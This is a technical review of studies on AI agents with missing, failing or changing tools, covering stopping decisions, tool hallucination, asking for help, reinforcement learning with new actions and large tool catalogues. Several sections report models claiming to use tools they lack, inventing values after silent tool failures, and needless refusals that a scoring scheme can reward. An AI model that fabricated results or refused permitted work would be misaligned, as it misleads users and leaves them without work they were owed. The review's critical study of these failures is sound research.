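Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem in text before answering. Reasoning cut the false continue rate from 75.7% to 61.1% for Qwen3.5-35B and from 72.4% to 57.8% for Qwen3.5-122B, but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% for the largest model, Qwen3.5-397B. These results do not fully support their introduction, where they write that reasoning consistently improves detection. Responses with reasoning on tended to suggest outside services the user could try, while those without it only stated that the model had no suitable tool.

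Splitting the agent into a planning model and an executing model produced a larger improvement. The paper's headline figure is a fall in the false continue rate, averaged over the datasets, from 54.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone to 17.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro executing plans by GPT-5.5. Since GPT-5.5 alone scores 23.5%, most of that fall could come from using a better model to decide whether to continue.

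The results for Qwen3.5-122B are better evidence that planning itself matters. Its false continue rate was 57.8% when it worked alone, 4.1% when it planned for GPT-5.5, and 2.6% when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B. Cheng and colleagues think a planner exposes a missing capability because it has to list the required capabilities before execution starts. But a planner that had become more likely to refuse any task would produce the same numbers.

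The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the pairs ran only on impossible tasks. If about 5% of the "impossible" tasks are solvable, as the human check suggests, an agent that continues on only 2.6% has probably stopped on some it could have finished.

The paper doesn't separately report how often single agents stopped needlessly, either. Its combined score credits an agent for stopping on impossible tasks and completing possible ones, but it counts both needless stops and botched attempts as failures. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B stopped most reliably but also solved the fewest original tasks, which could reflect excessive caution or weaker execution.

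For the pairs, Cheng and colleagues filled in the missing half of the score with the executor's success rate when it worked alone. A planner that replied "STOP" to every request, paired with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would therefore score about 76%, higher than the 67.9% scored by the best pairs in the paper. Yet that planner would handle only about 37% of the tasks correctly, averaged over the datasets.

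A better design tests the same agent on both versions of a task. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs in which a single change, for example to one tool, turns a task the agent should carry out into one it should decline. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so always refusing scores zero and random choices can't beat 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. That average covers eight situations, only one of which is insufficient tools; others include ambiguous requests and conflicting evidence. Some agents recognised the problem too late, for example by cancelling a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

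### Does training for reasoning lead to invented tools?

An agent that doesn't stop may pretend to have the missing tool. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha et al., 2025) measures this with SimpleToolHalluBench, which pairs 296 tools with requests that need them. In the no-tool condition, the user asks for a tool by name, but the model has no tools. In the distractor condition, the user describes a task, and the model has only an irrelevant tool. When asked to use `get_restaurant_address` in the no-tool condition, Qwen2.5-7B claimed to have used it and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

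Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged whether each response invented a tool or its use. Yin and colleagues found higher rates in the reasoning version of every model they compared, including these:

| Models compared | No tool | Distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
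| Kimi K2 → K2 Thinking | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

The size of the effect varies a lot. For Qwen3-8B in the no-tool condition, the increase is about four responses out of 296.

Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning to use tools. Training it to call tools without a reasoning step raised its no-tool rate only from 34.8% to 41.4%. When they required it to think before acting, the no-tool rate reached 90.2% and the distractor rate reached 100%. Training on mathematics problems without tools also raised both rates.

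They conclude that reasoning is most closely associated with the increase. The comparison is suggestive, but the model that reasoned also learned far more from its training. Its task reward rose from 0.22 to 0.45, while that of the model that didn't reason reached only 0.28. Some of the difference may therefore come from how thoroughly each model learned that calling tools earns reward.

The scoring is also strict, since the judge counts both direct answers and attempts to create the missing tool as hallucinations, even though creating the tool would be the right response in an agent such as DynaSaur. In the distractor condition, the prompts for reasoning and non-reasoning models differ, but both mention only calling functions and giving a final answer. FeasiGen's prompt offers a way to stop, which may partly explain why reasoning helped two of the three Qwen3.5 models there.

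Telling the trained model not to use tools that weren't provided barely helped, lowering its no-tool rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on examples of honest refusals lowered the rate to 55.8%. But the model's reward on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34, even though the training examples also included correct tool use to discourage needless refusals. So it may be hard to teach a model to refuse when it lacks a necessary tool without making it worse at tasks it can do.

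### Tools that fail without saying so

A tool can also be listed but return nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced models to call a tool for a value, such as an account balance, and always returned a bad result. Their main analysis covers 688 requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the prompt told the model to base its answer on the tool's output, 14.1% of responses either asserted a value the result didn't support or gave a false reason for withholding one.

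The rate of dishonest answers depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported its failure. None of the answers were dishonest in this sense when the response carried an error status, but 45.3% were when it carried a success status and a redacted value. That label covers inventing a plausible balance and also repeating the redaction placeholder as though it were the answer, which a user would probably notice. The result for explicit errors is encouraging because a call to a removed MCP tool also returns an error. The risk of a dishonest answer is much higher for the office agent with the unreadable invoice if `read_pdf` returns an empty page and reports success.

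Sethi and colleagues reduced the dishonest rate to 0.87% by requiring the model to write a line declaring the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. Telling the model to verify the result worked less well, probably because the instruction didn't say what to do if verification failed. The main experiments use one model and simulated tools, and a model from the same family did the labelling. Every result in the benchmark is also unusable, so the test can't measure how often the added line leads a model to reject good data. FeasiGen's tests of planners have the same omission.

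Making tools report their failures is a natural extension, but some tools can't do it. A search engine that returns irrelevant passages can't detect its own failure, as *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out, so the software has to predict when a refusal would be appropriate. An agent may also fail to act on a correct judgement. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents explicitly judged a source useless and kept querying it, even when they could see a running count of those judgements.

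### Asking for help

Stopping is wasteful if the agent could get what it needs by asking a person. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask. Its 300 programming and database tasks each contain three to five blockers, which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory pieces of information. For example, a database request might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent has all the tools it needs, plus `ask_human()`, which returns the missing information if a question targets a blocker and "irrelevant question" otherwise. Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* confirms that the prompt tells agents that this human is available and when to ask.

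The measure of asking, Ask-F1, penalises both silence and pestering. Precision $P$ is the share of questions that target a blocker, recall $R$ is the share of blockers the agent asks about, and

$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An agent that uncovers four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, and scores 14.5%.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the information, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for missing information. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. GPT-5.5 had the highest combined success rate on the fuller leaderboard, at 29%, and asked questions about 53% of the blockers. These success rates understate the models' judgement, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with an 80% chance of resolving each of four blockers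 would resolve all four in only about 41% of attempts, assuming independence.

Agents often had to start work before they could see what was missing. In the database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the blockers when it could inspect the database, but only 11% with just the task description and `ask_human()`. This is a problem for any scheme that requires a verdict before the first step, as FeasiGen's prompt does. A missing tool may be easier to notice than a missing definition because the agent can check a list of its tools, but it still has to know that the task will require that tool.

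Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. They gave it 0.3 points for a question that hit a blocker, subtracted 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, and added a final reward for the share of blockers found. On the question rewards alone, asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of a hit exceeds one in four. Both Ask-F1 and task success improved on held-out tasks, and training on either database or programming tasks also helped with the other. The tests used only 30 held-out tasks per domain, but they suggest that models can learn to ask without becoming less useful.

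HiL-Bench's tasks lack information that a person can supply, such as the meaning of "quick". That person may not be able to restore a missing payment tool, but could often grant access to another tool or make the payment. FeasiGen's tasks rule out such help. Its method of removing a necessary tool works only with closed tool lists, because an agent that can search for a replacement, as in Δτ-Bench, or write one, as in DynaSaur, may still be able to complete the task.

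## Reinforcement learning when new actions are added

An agent that is given a tool it lacked still has to learn when to use it. An agent built on a language model can read the tool's description, but in classical reinforcement learning, an agent typically picks actions from a numbered list and learns from rewards what each action is good for. In *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020) studied how such an agent can cope when the list grows, and how much it can lose by having too few actions.

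### One output per action

A policy network usually ends in a layer with one output per action. If $x(s)$ is the list of features that the network computes for state $s$, and $w_i$ is a row of learned weights for action $a_i$, then

$$\pi(a_i\mid s)=\frac{e^{w_i\cdot x(s)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{w_j\cdot x(s)}}.$$

Suppose an agent in a maze has learned to move up, down, left and right, and its developers add a jump. The network has four rows of weights, one for each move, so it gives no probability for jumping. The developers can add a fifth row, but they have to choose its starting weights. Random weights would make the agent jump at arbitrary moments, and weights that always produced a very low score would make it almost never jump. The agent needs more training to learn where jumping helps.

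Training an agent to use new actions can take millions of steps. In *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, Jain, Szot and Lim (2020) gave agents a new set of tools in a physics puzzle. An agent trained from scratch took about 3 million steps to match what their method achieved with no retraining. An agent that kept the old network and replaced only its last layer still took over 1 million steps.

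A fixed output layer can hurt performance even when the number of actions stays the same. Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023) found in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* that a model with such a layer did worse after they shuffled the order of its actions, because it had learned to associate each output with a particular action.

### The lifelong Markov decision process

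Chandak and colleagues describe a growing action list with what they call a lifelong Markov decision process,

$$\mathscr L=(\mathcal M_0,\mathcal E,\mathcal D,\mathcal F).$$

Here $\mathcal M_0=(\mathcal S,\mathcal A,P,R,\gamma,d_0)$ is an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the whole state. The distribution of starting states is $d_0$, and the action set $\mathcal A$ starts empty. The set $\mathcal E\subseteq\mathbb R^d$ contains every action that could become available, each represented as a point with $d$ coordinates. For a robot's movements the coordinates might be distances in each direction, and for tutorial videos they might be topic, difficulty and length. The probability that new actions arrive just before episode $\tau$ is $\mathcal F(\tau)$, and $\mathcal D$ contains the distributions they are drawn from.

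The agent never sees these points. An unknown function $\phi$ turns each one into a bare label, such as "action 57". If $\mathcal A_k$ is the set of labels that arrives at the $k$th change, the available set grows by union:

$$\mathcal A^{(k)}=\mathcal A^{(k-1)}\cup\mathcal A_k.$$

The states, the rewards, the discount factor and the effects of the existing actions stay the same. Everything the agent has learned therefore remains true, which makes the problem easier in one respect than the rule changes in SAIL-ON's Monopoly. The agent's old policy still earns the same reward, although a better policy may now exist.

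The theory assumes that rewards depend only on the state and lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. It also assumes that nearby actions have similar effects:

$$\lVert P(\cdot\mid s,e_i)-P(\cdot\mid s,e_j)\rVert_1\le\rho\,\lVert e_i-e_j\rVert_1 .$$

The constant $\rho$ limits how quickly the effects can change from one point to another. Without some assumption like this, experience with the old actions would not help predict the effects of the new ones.

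### Choosing a point instead of an action

The algorithm, called LAICA, splits the policy in two. One component, $\beta(e\mid s)$, takes the state and chooses a point $e$ in an estimated version of the action space. The other, $\hat\phi$, maps that point to an available action:

$$\hat\phi(a\mid e)=\frac{e^{w_a\cdot e}}{\sum_{b\in\mathcal A^{(k)}}e^{w_b\cdot e}}.$$

Adding actions requires no new parameters in $\beta$. Each new action still needs a new row in $\hat\phi$, just as it did in the ordinary network, but LAICA can learn this row without any rewards.

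To do so, the agent takes random actions and records what happens as transitions $(s,a,s')$. A third component, $q(e\mid s,s')$, looks at the states before and after an action and estimates which point caused the change. $\hat\phi$ then has to recover the actual action from that point. LAICA trains the two together to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{e\sim q}\big[\log\hat\phi(a\mid e)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(e\mid s,s')\,\|\,p(e)\big).$$

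The first term is high when $\hat\phi$ identifies the right action. The second term uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to keep the points close to a simple bell-shaped distribution $p$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. $\hat\phi$ cannot tell apart actions that have the same effect, so those actions should end up with similar rows.

When new actions arrive, LAICA keeps everything it has learned and adds rows to $\hat\phi$. It collects a new batch of random transitions and updates $\hat\phi$ and $q$. Then it freezes $\hat\phi$ and improves $\beta$ with ordinary reinforcement learning.

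For example, suppose the maze agent has learned to head up and to the right from a certain spot, but has only had separate "up" and "right" actions. If its developers add a diagonal move, the agent can learn from a few trials where that move leads. $\beta$ may already output a point close to that move, and if so, the agent can use the move there without first receiving a reward for it.

The need for random trials limits where the method can be used. After each change, Chandak and colleagues used 500 random trajectories in a maze and 2,000 in their recommendation tasks, which is easy in a simulation. But they mention drug prescription as an area where new actions keep appearing, and a hospital can't prescribe new drugs at random to learn what they do.

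### How much the missing actions can cost

Let $\mu^*$ be the best policy for an agent that can use every action in $\mathcal E$, and $\pi_k^*$ the best policy with only the actions available after change $k$. If $V(\pi)$ is the discounted reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect from the start, the paper's first theorem limits the shortfall to

$$V(\mu^*)-V(\pi_k^*)\le R_{\max}\cdot\rho\,\epsilon_k\cdot\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

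For the proof to hold, $\epsilon_k$ must be the greatest distance from any point in $\mathcal E$ to the nearest available action. The proof replaces each action that $\mu^*$ would take with the nearest available one. Each replacement shifts the probabilities of the next state by at most $\rho\epsilon_k$. These shifts carry over into later states, which contributes a factor of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and adding up the rewards contributes a further factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Since $\pi_k^*$ is the best policy with the available actions, it does at least as well as this imitation of $\mu^*$.

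Suppose the actions are valve settings from 0 (closed) to 1 (open), and the agent can choose only 0, 0.5 or 1. The worst cases are when the ideal setting is 0.25 or 0.75, since both are 0.25 from the nearest available setting. Adding these two settings reduces the greatest distance to 0.125, which halves the bound.

The paper's printed definition of $\epsilon_k$ instead uses the distance between neighbouring available actions. In this example, that distance also halves after the addition, from 0.5 to 0.25, but the definition doesn't work in general. If the only settings were 0 and 0.01, the printed $\epsilon_k$ would be 0.01, even though the fully open position would be 0.99 from the nearest setting.

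The bound is also loose. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\rho=1$, adding the two settings lowers it from $22.5R_{\max}$ to $11.25R_{\max}$. But the values of two policies can differ by at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)=20R_{\max}$, so the first figure is uninformative. With $\gamma=0.99$, which the maze experiment uses, the bound is informative only if $\rho\epsilon_k$ is below about 0.02. The bound is more useful for showing that a denser set of actions helps than for predicting how much it helps.

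Chandak and colleagues also prove that the shortfall eventually vanishes if new actions keep arriving and can land anywhere in $\mathcal E$. If every new valve setting were instead below 0.5, an agent that needed 0.75 would stay more than 0.25 away however many settings it received.

These results concern the best possible policy and don't cover how long an agent will take to find it. A second theorem allows for an imperfect $\hat\phi$ by replacing $\rho\epsilon_k$ with $\rho\epsilon_k+\delta_k$, where $\delta_k$ measures how far the effects of the recovered actions can differ from those of the real ones.

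### The experiments

The maze agent had eight actuators, each pushing it in a different direction. It could switch each one on or off, which gives $2^8=256$ actions. The other two tasks were to recommend video tutorials from a pool of 1,498 and tools in a media editor from a pool of 1,843. Both used simulated users, modelled on logs of 29 million and 1.75 billion clicks respectively. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020), an overview of such work at Adobe, gives changing shop offers and film catalogues as everyday examples of the same problem.

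In each task, the experimenters split the actions at random into five equal sets. The agent started with one set and received another at each of four changes. One baseline started learning from scratch after every change, while the other kept its policy and added new rows to the last layer.

Chandak and colleagues report that the better of two versions of LAICA performed almost twice as well as both baselines on all three tasks. The baseline with added rows preserved what it had learned but made poor use of the new actions, and it failed completely on some runs in the maze.

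Adaptation doesn't explain all of LAICA's advantage, because LAICA was already ahead before the first new actions were added. Learning which actions are alike helps with any long list of actions, even one that never changes.

The random split also suits LAICA's main assumption, because each new set of actions is sampled from the same pool as the old ones. The maze is an extreme case because opposite actuators cancel out. If all eight are equally strong, the 256 actions produce only $3^4=81$ different moves, so many of the "new" actions must have been exact duplicates of old ones.

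Chandak and colleagues don't expect LAICA to work when new actions have no relation to earlier ones, such as products in a completely new category. The office agent with the unreadable invoice might have this problem, because converting an .odt file has little in common with editing a spreadsheet or sending an email. LAICA also needs someone else to supply the new actions, unlike DynaSaur, which writes its own.

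### Using new actions without retraining

At about the same time, Jain and colleagues removed the need to retrain after each addition. Their agent receives separate observations of each action, such as recordings of a test ball bouncing off a tool. One network compresses these into a representation $c_i$, and another scores each available action from $c_i$ and the current state. The same two networks can therefore handle any number of new tools.

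The agent did reasonably well in the physics puzzles even with kinds of tool it had never used, such as fans and conveyor belts, though its performance fell gradually as the test tools became less like those in training. Someone also has to provide observations of each action. In *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations*, Alchihabi, Zhang and Guo (2025) reduce this requirement by learning representations from only a few observations per action, and they report better results than earlier methods.

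One of Jain and colleagues' comparisons raises a doubt about LAICA's design. A policy that chose a point in the representation space and took the nearest action did worse than one that scored each action directly, probably because closeness in that space doesn't always match usefulness for the task. But they didn't test LAICA itself, which learns its mapping from points to actions and keeps training after a change.

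Sinii and colleagues went further and dropped the assumption that similar actions have similar representations. Their model, Headless-AD, assigns each action a random vector that contains no information about what the action does, so the model has to infer this from the history of actions and rewards in its context, with its weights frozen. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a policy of this kind is in effect a learning algorithm.

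After training with 50 actions in a grid world, Headless-AD kept its performance when tested with 125, of which 75 were new. But the action set stayed constant during each test, so the experiments don't show what happens when an action is added partway through. The model also loses some precision when there are more actions than dimensions in the vectors that represent them. Sinii and colleagues warn that, because the model learns by trying actions, it may take harmful ones before it learns that they are inappropriate.

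### Removed actions and changing goals

The lifelong Markov decision process only adds actions. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning*, also studied removing them, using a learned action representation similar to LAICA's. They trained agents on three action sets in sequence and then averaged their returns over all three. In a grid world where the sets grew, their method scored 0.90, slightly more than the 0.86 for ordinary continued training. Where the sets shrank, their method scored 0.80, compared with 0.52 for continued training.

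Forgetting explains part of the second gap. Agents that finished training with three actions had to use the earlier set of seven again in the final test, and ordinary training had made them forget how. The action sets here were also far smaller than LAICA's, which may be why a learned representation helped so little when actions were added. In the video game Atlantis, Pan and colleagues' method scored highest of those compared when actions were removed, but it scored only about a ninth as much as an agent with constant access to all the action sets.

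de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026), in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, allow the rewards to change as well. Their agent, MORPHIN, keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. A new action gets a row of zeros, and the agent goes back to exploring as much as it did at the start. This requires no resemblance between old and new actions, but it also gives the agent no head start with the new one. In a small grid, MORPHIN learned to use a new jump, while an ordinary learner kept to its old route.

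The paper's headline figure, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency, comes from a separate test in which the goal moved. MORPHIN detects such changes by monitoring its rewards, but in a traffic simulation it missed a fall in traffic because the new rewards were within the range it had already seen. A table of this kind is also practical only for small problems. De la Rosa and colleagues leave larger problems and the removal of actions to future work.

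### New outputs for a language model

Language models offer another source of information about a new action, which is its name. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language*, add outputs to a model's last layer for actions such as opening a calculator. They set the starting weights so that the model is about as likely to choose the action as to write its description:

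$$\pi(a\mid h)\approx\pi(\mathrm{desc}(a)\mid h),$$

where $h$ is the text so far. A new "calculate" action therefore starts with the weights for the word "calculate", which is a much better guess than zeros or random numbers.

The model may still never try the action. During training, the algorithm therefore sometimes forces the model to take it at a point where the word would have been plausible, and compares the reward with that of the original attempt. On a task of combining given numbers to reach a target, this method beat models that called their tools through text by 26.3%. The method still requires reinforcement learning for the new outputs.

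Most agents built on language models avoid that training because they call tools by writing text and can name a new tool with their existing vocabulary. Developers only need to add the tool's description to the context, but the agent then has to pick the right tool from a list that may be very long.

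## Δτ-Bench: finding tools in a catalogue that keeps changing

A large company may have hundreds of tools for its agents, and the departments that own them may rename, split or withdraw them at any time. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan et al., 2026) tests how well agents find and use tools in a catalogue like this. The best agent completed 42.27% of the benchmark's tasks. Agents had trouble both finding the right tools and using them.

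### Why the whole catalogue doesn't go in the prompt

The model has to read every tool definition in its prompt. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of five MCP servers with 58 tools. Their definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user has typed anything, and GitHub's 35 tools account for nearly half of that. Anthropic has seen definitions take up 134,000 tokens in its own systems.

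The harness also resends the definitions every time it calls the model. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of simulated apps for tasks such as chatting, shopping and trading stocks, with more than 300 tools that take about 30,000 tokens to describe. A task with 11 rounds of tool calls needs 12 calls to the model, which therefore processes about 360,000 tokens of definitions. Providers charge less for repeated text. If the 11 repeats are charged at a tenth of the normal price, roughly the discount in the paper's example, the definitions cost the same as 63,000 tokens at full price.

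Long lists can also lead to worse choices. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are picking the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. Newer models seem to be less affected. When Li and colleagues added irrelevant tools to the list, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer tasks once there were more than 300 candidates, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely maintained their performance.

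### How tool retrieval works

Alternatively, the agent can search for tools. The software first builds an index of the tools' names and descriptions. When the agent needs a capability, it writes a query such as "create a pull request". The index returns the closest matches, and the harness loads their full definitions into the context so that the agent can call them. Some indexes match words, while others use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings.

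Anthropic released a feature of this kind, the Tool Search Tool, in November 2025. Developers mark most tools with `defer_loading: true`, which keeps their definitions out of the initial prompt. The search tool itself takes about 500 tokens, and the three to five tools that a task typically needs add about 3,000. In Anthropic's example with more than 50 tools, the context used before work begins falls from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. (Anthropic calls this an 85% reduction, but these figures give 89%.)

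Accuracy also improved in Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. The smaller gain for the newer model fits the evidence that newer models are better at ignoring irrelevant tools. Anthropic didn't publish the tests, so it's hard to know how well the result applies to other catalogues.

Li and colleagues found the opposite effect, including for Opus 4. These are the shares of tasks that two models solved:

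| Tools the model could see | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| The 30 closest to the request | 13.5% | 11.3% |
| The 60 closest to the request | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| Those it searched for during the task | 36.9% | 25.5% |

They think retrieval did worse because their tools depend on one another. To send a message in the simulated chat app, an agent may first have to turn on network acceleration, look up the recipient's ID and unblock the contact. The user only mentions sending a message, so a search based on the request is unlikely to return the other tools. An agent that can search again during the task can look for a missing step after an error, but it still has to guess that such a tool exists.

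The two sets of tests also differ in ways that favour Anthropic's feature. Tool definitions in Anthropic's five-server example average almost 950 tokens, compared with about 100 in ComplexMCP, so leaving them out saves much more. Li and colleagues also used a small embedding model for the search, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. Their benchmark has only 47 tasks, of which human volunteers solved 93.6%. Still, when tool definitions are short and the tools depend on one another, loading the whole list may be worth the extra tokens.

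### Adding a tool can make old text expensive

Retrieval can also interfere with prompt caching. A provider that offers caching stores its processing of a request and reuses it for the next request, up to the first difference in the text. Zha, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CacheRouter* that tool definitions sit near the front of the request, so adding one forces the provider to process everything after it again. DeepSeek charges about 30 times as much for uncached input as for cached input. If a 60,000-token conversation follows the tool list, adding one tool makes that conversation cost about 30 times as much in the next request as it would with an unchanged list.

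CacheRouter therefore never changes the main model's tool list, which contains a few core tools and one called `INTERNAL_ROUTER`. When the main model calls the router, a second model receives a conversation summary of at most 800 characters and up to five candidate tools from the full catalogue. The second model calls one of these tools and returns the result, but the main model never sees the tool's definition.

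If a fraction $h$ of the input tokens comes from the cache, the input costs

$$(1-h)+\frac{h}{30}$$

of what it would cost without caching. Zha and colleagues measured hit rates of 90.99% over 55 test queries and 95.2% in a conversation of 30 turns, which bring the cost down to 12.0% and 8.0%.

These figures don't show that the router causes the savings. In the 55-query test, the prototype had only 11 tools, few enough to include in every request, and an agent that always sent the same 11 definitions would also get many cache hits. Zha and colleagues describe their tests as a feasibility check and don't compare the design with other systems. The short summary could also leave out a detail that the second model needs for the tool's arguments. Anthropic's feature handles caching more simply. It adds a definition to the context only after the model has searched for it, so the system prompt and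 core tools stay the same.

### Six versions of one catalogue

Δτ-Bench has 1,588 tasks in 42 domains, such as booking artists, servicing farm equipment and managing clinical procedures. Each domain has a simulated database and a set of functions that read or change it. The artist-booking database, for example, holds artists, clients, events and bookings. Tasks require about five function calls on average. Qiao and colleagues ran each intended solution against the database and kept only the tasks where every call worked. They split these into 1,191 tasks for training and 397 for testing.

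A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, plays the user. It has a private handbook with the full request, but its opening message leaves out some details, which it supplies when the agent asks.

To make new versions of the catalogue, another language model proposes renaming a function or altering its parameters, splitting a function into several, or merging several functions into one. An automatic test then checks that the new functions have the same effects as the old ones. The old functions sometimes disappear and sometimes stay available, in which case the agent has to choose between overlapping tools. Some descriptions also become incomplete or out of date, although the tools work as before.

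The catalogue has six versions. The first contains 892 tools, and the later ones contain between 799 and 890. Each update withdraws 120 to 200 tools, adds 110 to 196 and modifies 147 to 176. The five updates withdraw 778 tools in total, so much of an agent's tool list from the first version would be useless by the sixth.

### Measuring the route an agent takes

A task stays the same in every version, but the shortest way to complete it can change. Suppose booking an artist originally takes four calls (the function names are made up): `find_artist`, `check_availability`, `create_booking` and `notify_client`. If a new version adds `book_if_available`, which combines the middle two, the task takes three calls. If a version instead replaces `create_booking` with `draft_booking` and `confirm_booking`, it takes five.

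Qiao and colleagues find the best route with dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by building on the solutions to smaller ones. Let $C(j)$ be the lowest cost of doing the first $j$ of the original functions, and let $c(i,j)$ be the lowest cost of doing functions $i+1$ to $j$ as one block with the tools now available. If no such tools exist, $c(i,j)$ is infinite. The search can then be written as

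$$C(0)=0,\qquad C(j)=\min_{0\le i<j}\big[C(i)+c(i,j)\big].$$

With `book_if_available` in the catalogue, $C(1)=1$, $C(2)=2$, $C(3)=2$ and $C(4)=3$. $C(3)$ is no higher than $C(2)$ because the combined tool can directly follow `find_artist`. The benchmark computes two reference paths this way, one with the fewest calls and one with the lowest total cost. A language model rates the cost of each tool from 1 to 10.

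An agent's success-weighted path efficiency over $N$ tasks is

$$\text{SPE}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i\,\min\!\left(\frac{W_i}{\widehat W_i},\,1\right),$$

where $S_i$ is 1 if the agent completes task $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $W_i$ is the length or cost of the reference path, and $\widehat W_i$ is that of the agent's own path. If the reference path has 4 calls and the agent uses 6, the agent scores 0.67 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The measure also penalises useful caution, since an agent that looks up a booking to check that it went through has made an extra call.

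### Finding the tools and using them

Results for five of the nine entries show the pattern:

| Agent | Success | Retrieval recall | Retrieval precision | SPE (calls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 42.27% | 90.36% | 19.90% | 26.93% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.65% | 87.51% | 19.30% | 25.49% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33.29% | 79.00% | 18.65% | 13.49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.74% | 81.08% | 20.21% | 23.11% |
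| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.00% | 69.98% | 18.24% | 16.87% |

Recall is the share of the reference path's tools that the agent loaded into its context, and precision is the share of the loaded tools that were on the reference path. If a task needs five different tools, a recall of 90% and a precision of 20% mean the agent loaded about 23 tools to get four or five of the right ones. This low precision may not be a serious fault, because an irrelevant definition uses some tokens, while a missing tool can make the task impossible. An older tool that does the same job also counts as irrelevant if it isn't on the reference path.

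GPT-5.5 succeeded on 10.5 percentage points more tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, than on its own. As with ARC-AGI-3, the harness made a large difference to the same model's performance. Higher recall probably explains some of the gain, but Qiao and colleagues don't test which features of Codex were responsible. The Codex agent was less efficient on the tasks it completed, perhaps because it kept going on harder ones. Dividing SPE by the success rate gives 64% for Codex and 73% for GPT-5.5 alone.

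In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded more often when Qiao and colleagues limited its search to the right domain. Success rose again when they supplied only the tools relevant to the task, in any version, and again when they removed those that were out of date or unnecessary. Telling the model the order in which to call the remaining tools brought no further improvement. They conclude that the remaining difficulty is mostly in using the tools correctly and efficiently, not in planning.

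These results show how well the models handle a large, badly documented catalogue, but none of them directly measures adaptation to change. The models began each task without experience of earlier versions, so they had nothing outdated to unlearn. An experiment on the effect of change needs agents that carry something over from one version to the next.

### Skills that refer to old tools

Qiao and colleagues therefore tested four methods that learn skills from earlier runs. A skill for booking artists might be to call `check_availability` and then `create_booking`. If the catalogue no longer has `create_booking`, an agent that follows the skill gets an error. A new shortcut can be harder to notice because the old procedure still works, as with the unlocked door in NovGrid.

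In the first version, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with any of the four methods than with no skills. But with AutoSkill, one of the four, it had a lower success rate than with no skills in versions 3 and 5. SkillOpt had the highest success rate of the four in every version, but creating and revising its skills took about 3 million tokens per task, two to three times as many as the other methods.

Two other measures apply the path-efficiency score to only some of the tasks. The improvement discovery rate covers tasks whose reference path has just become shorter or cheaper, and the degradation adaptation rate covers those whose path has just become longer or more expensive. In version 3, AutoSkill and another method, EvoSkill, scored zero on the degradation adaptation rate measured in calls, while the model without skills scored 11.11%. That is one in nine, so the group of tasks may have been very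 small. Neither measure compares an agent with its own earlier performance, so an agent that is good at every version will score well on both without having adapted.

### STEWARD

Qiao and colleagues propose a manager called STEWARD that tracks which skills depend on which tools. Its library has planning skills for whole tasks, "atomic" skills for reusable operations within them, and tool skills that explain how to call a particular tool. Each atomic skill lists the tools it needs. When a new version withdraws one of those tools, STEWARD marks the skill as inactive, so the agent no longer receives advice it can't follow. It keeps the inactive skill in case the tool returns.

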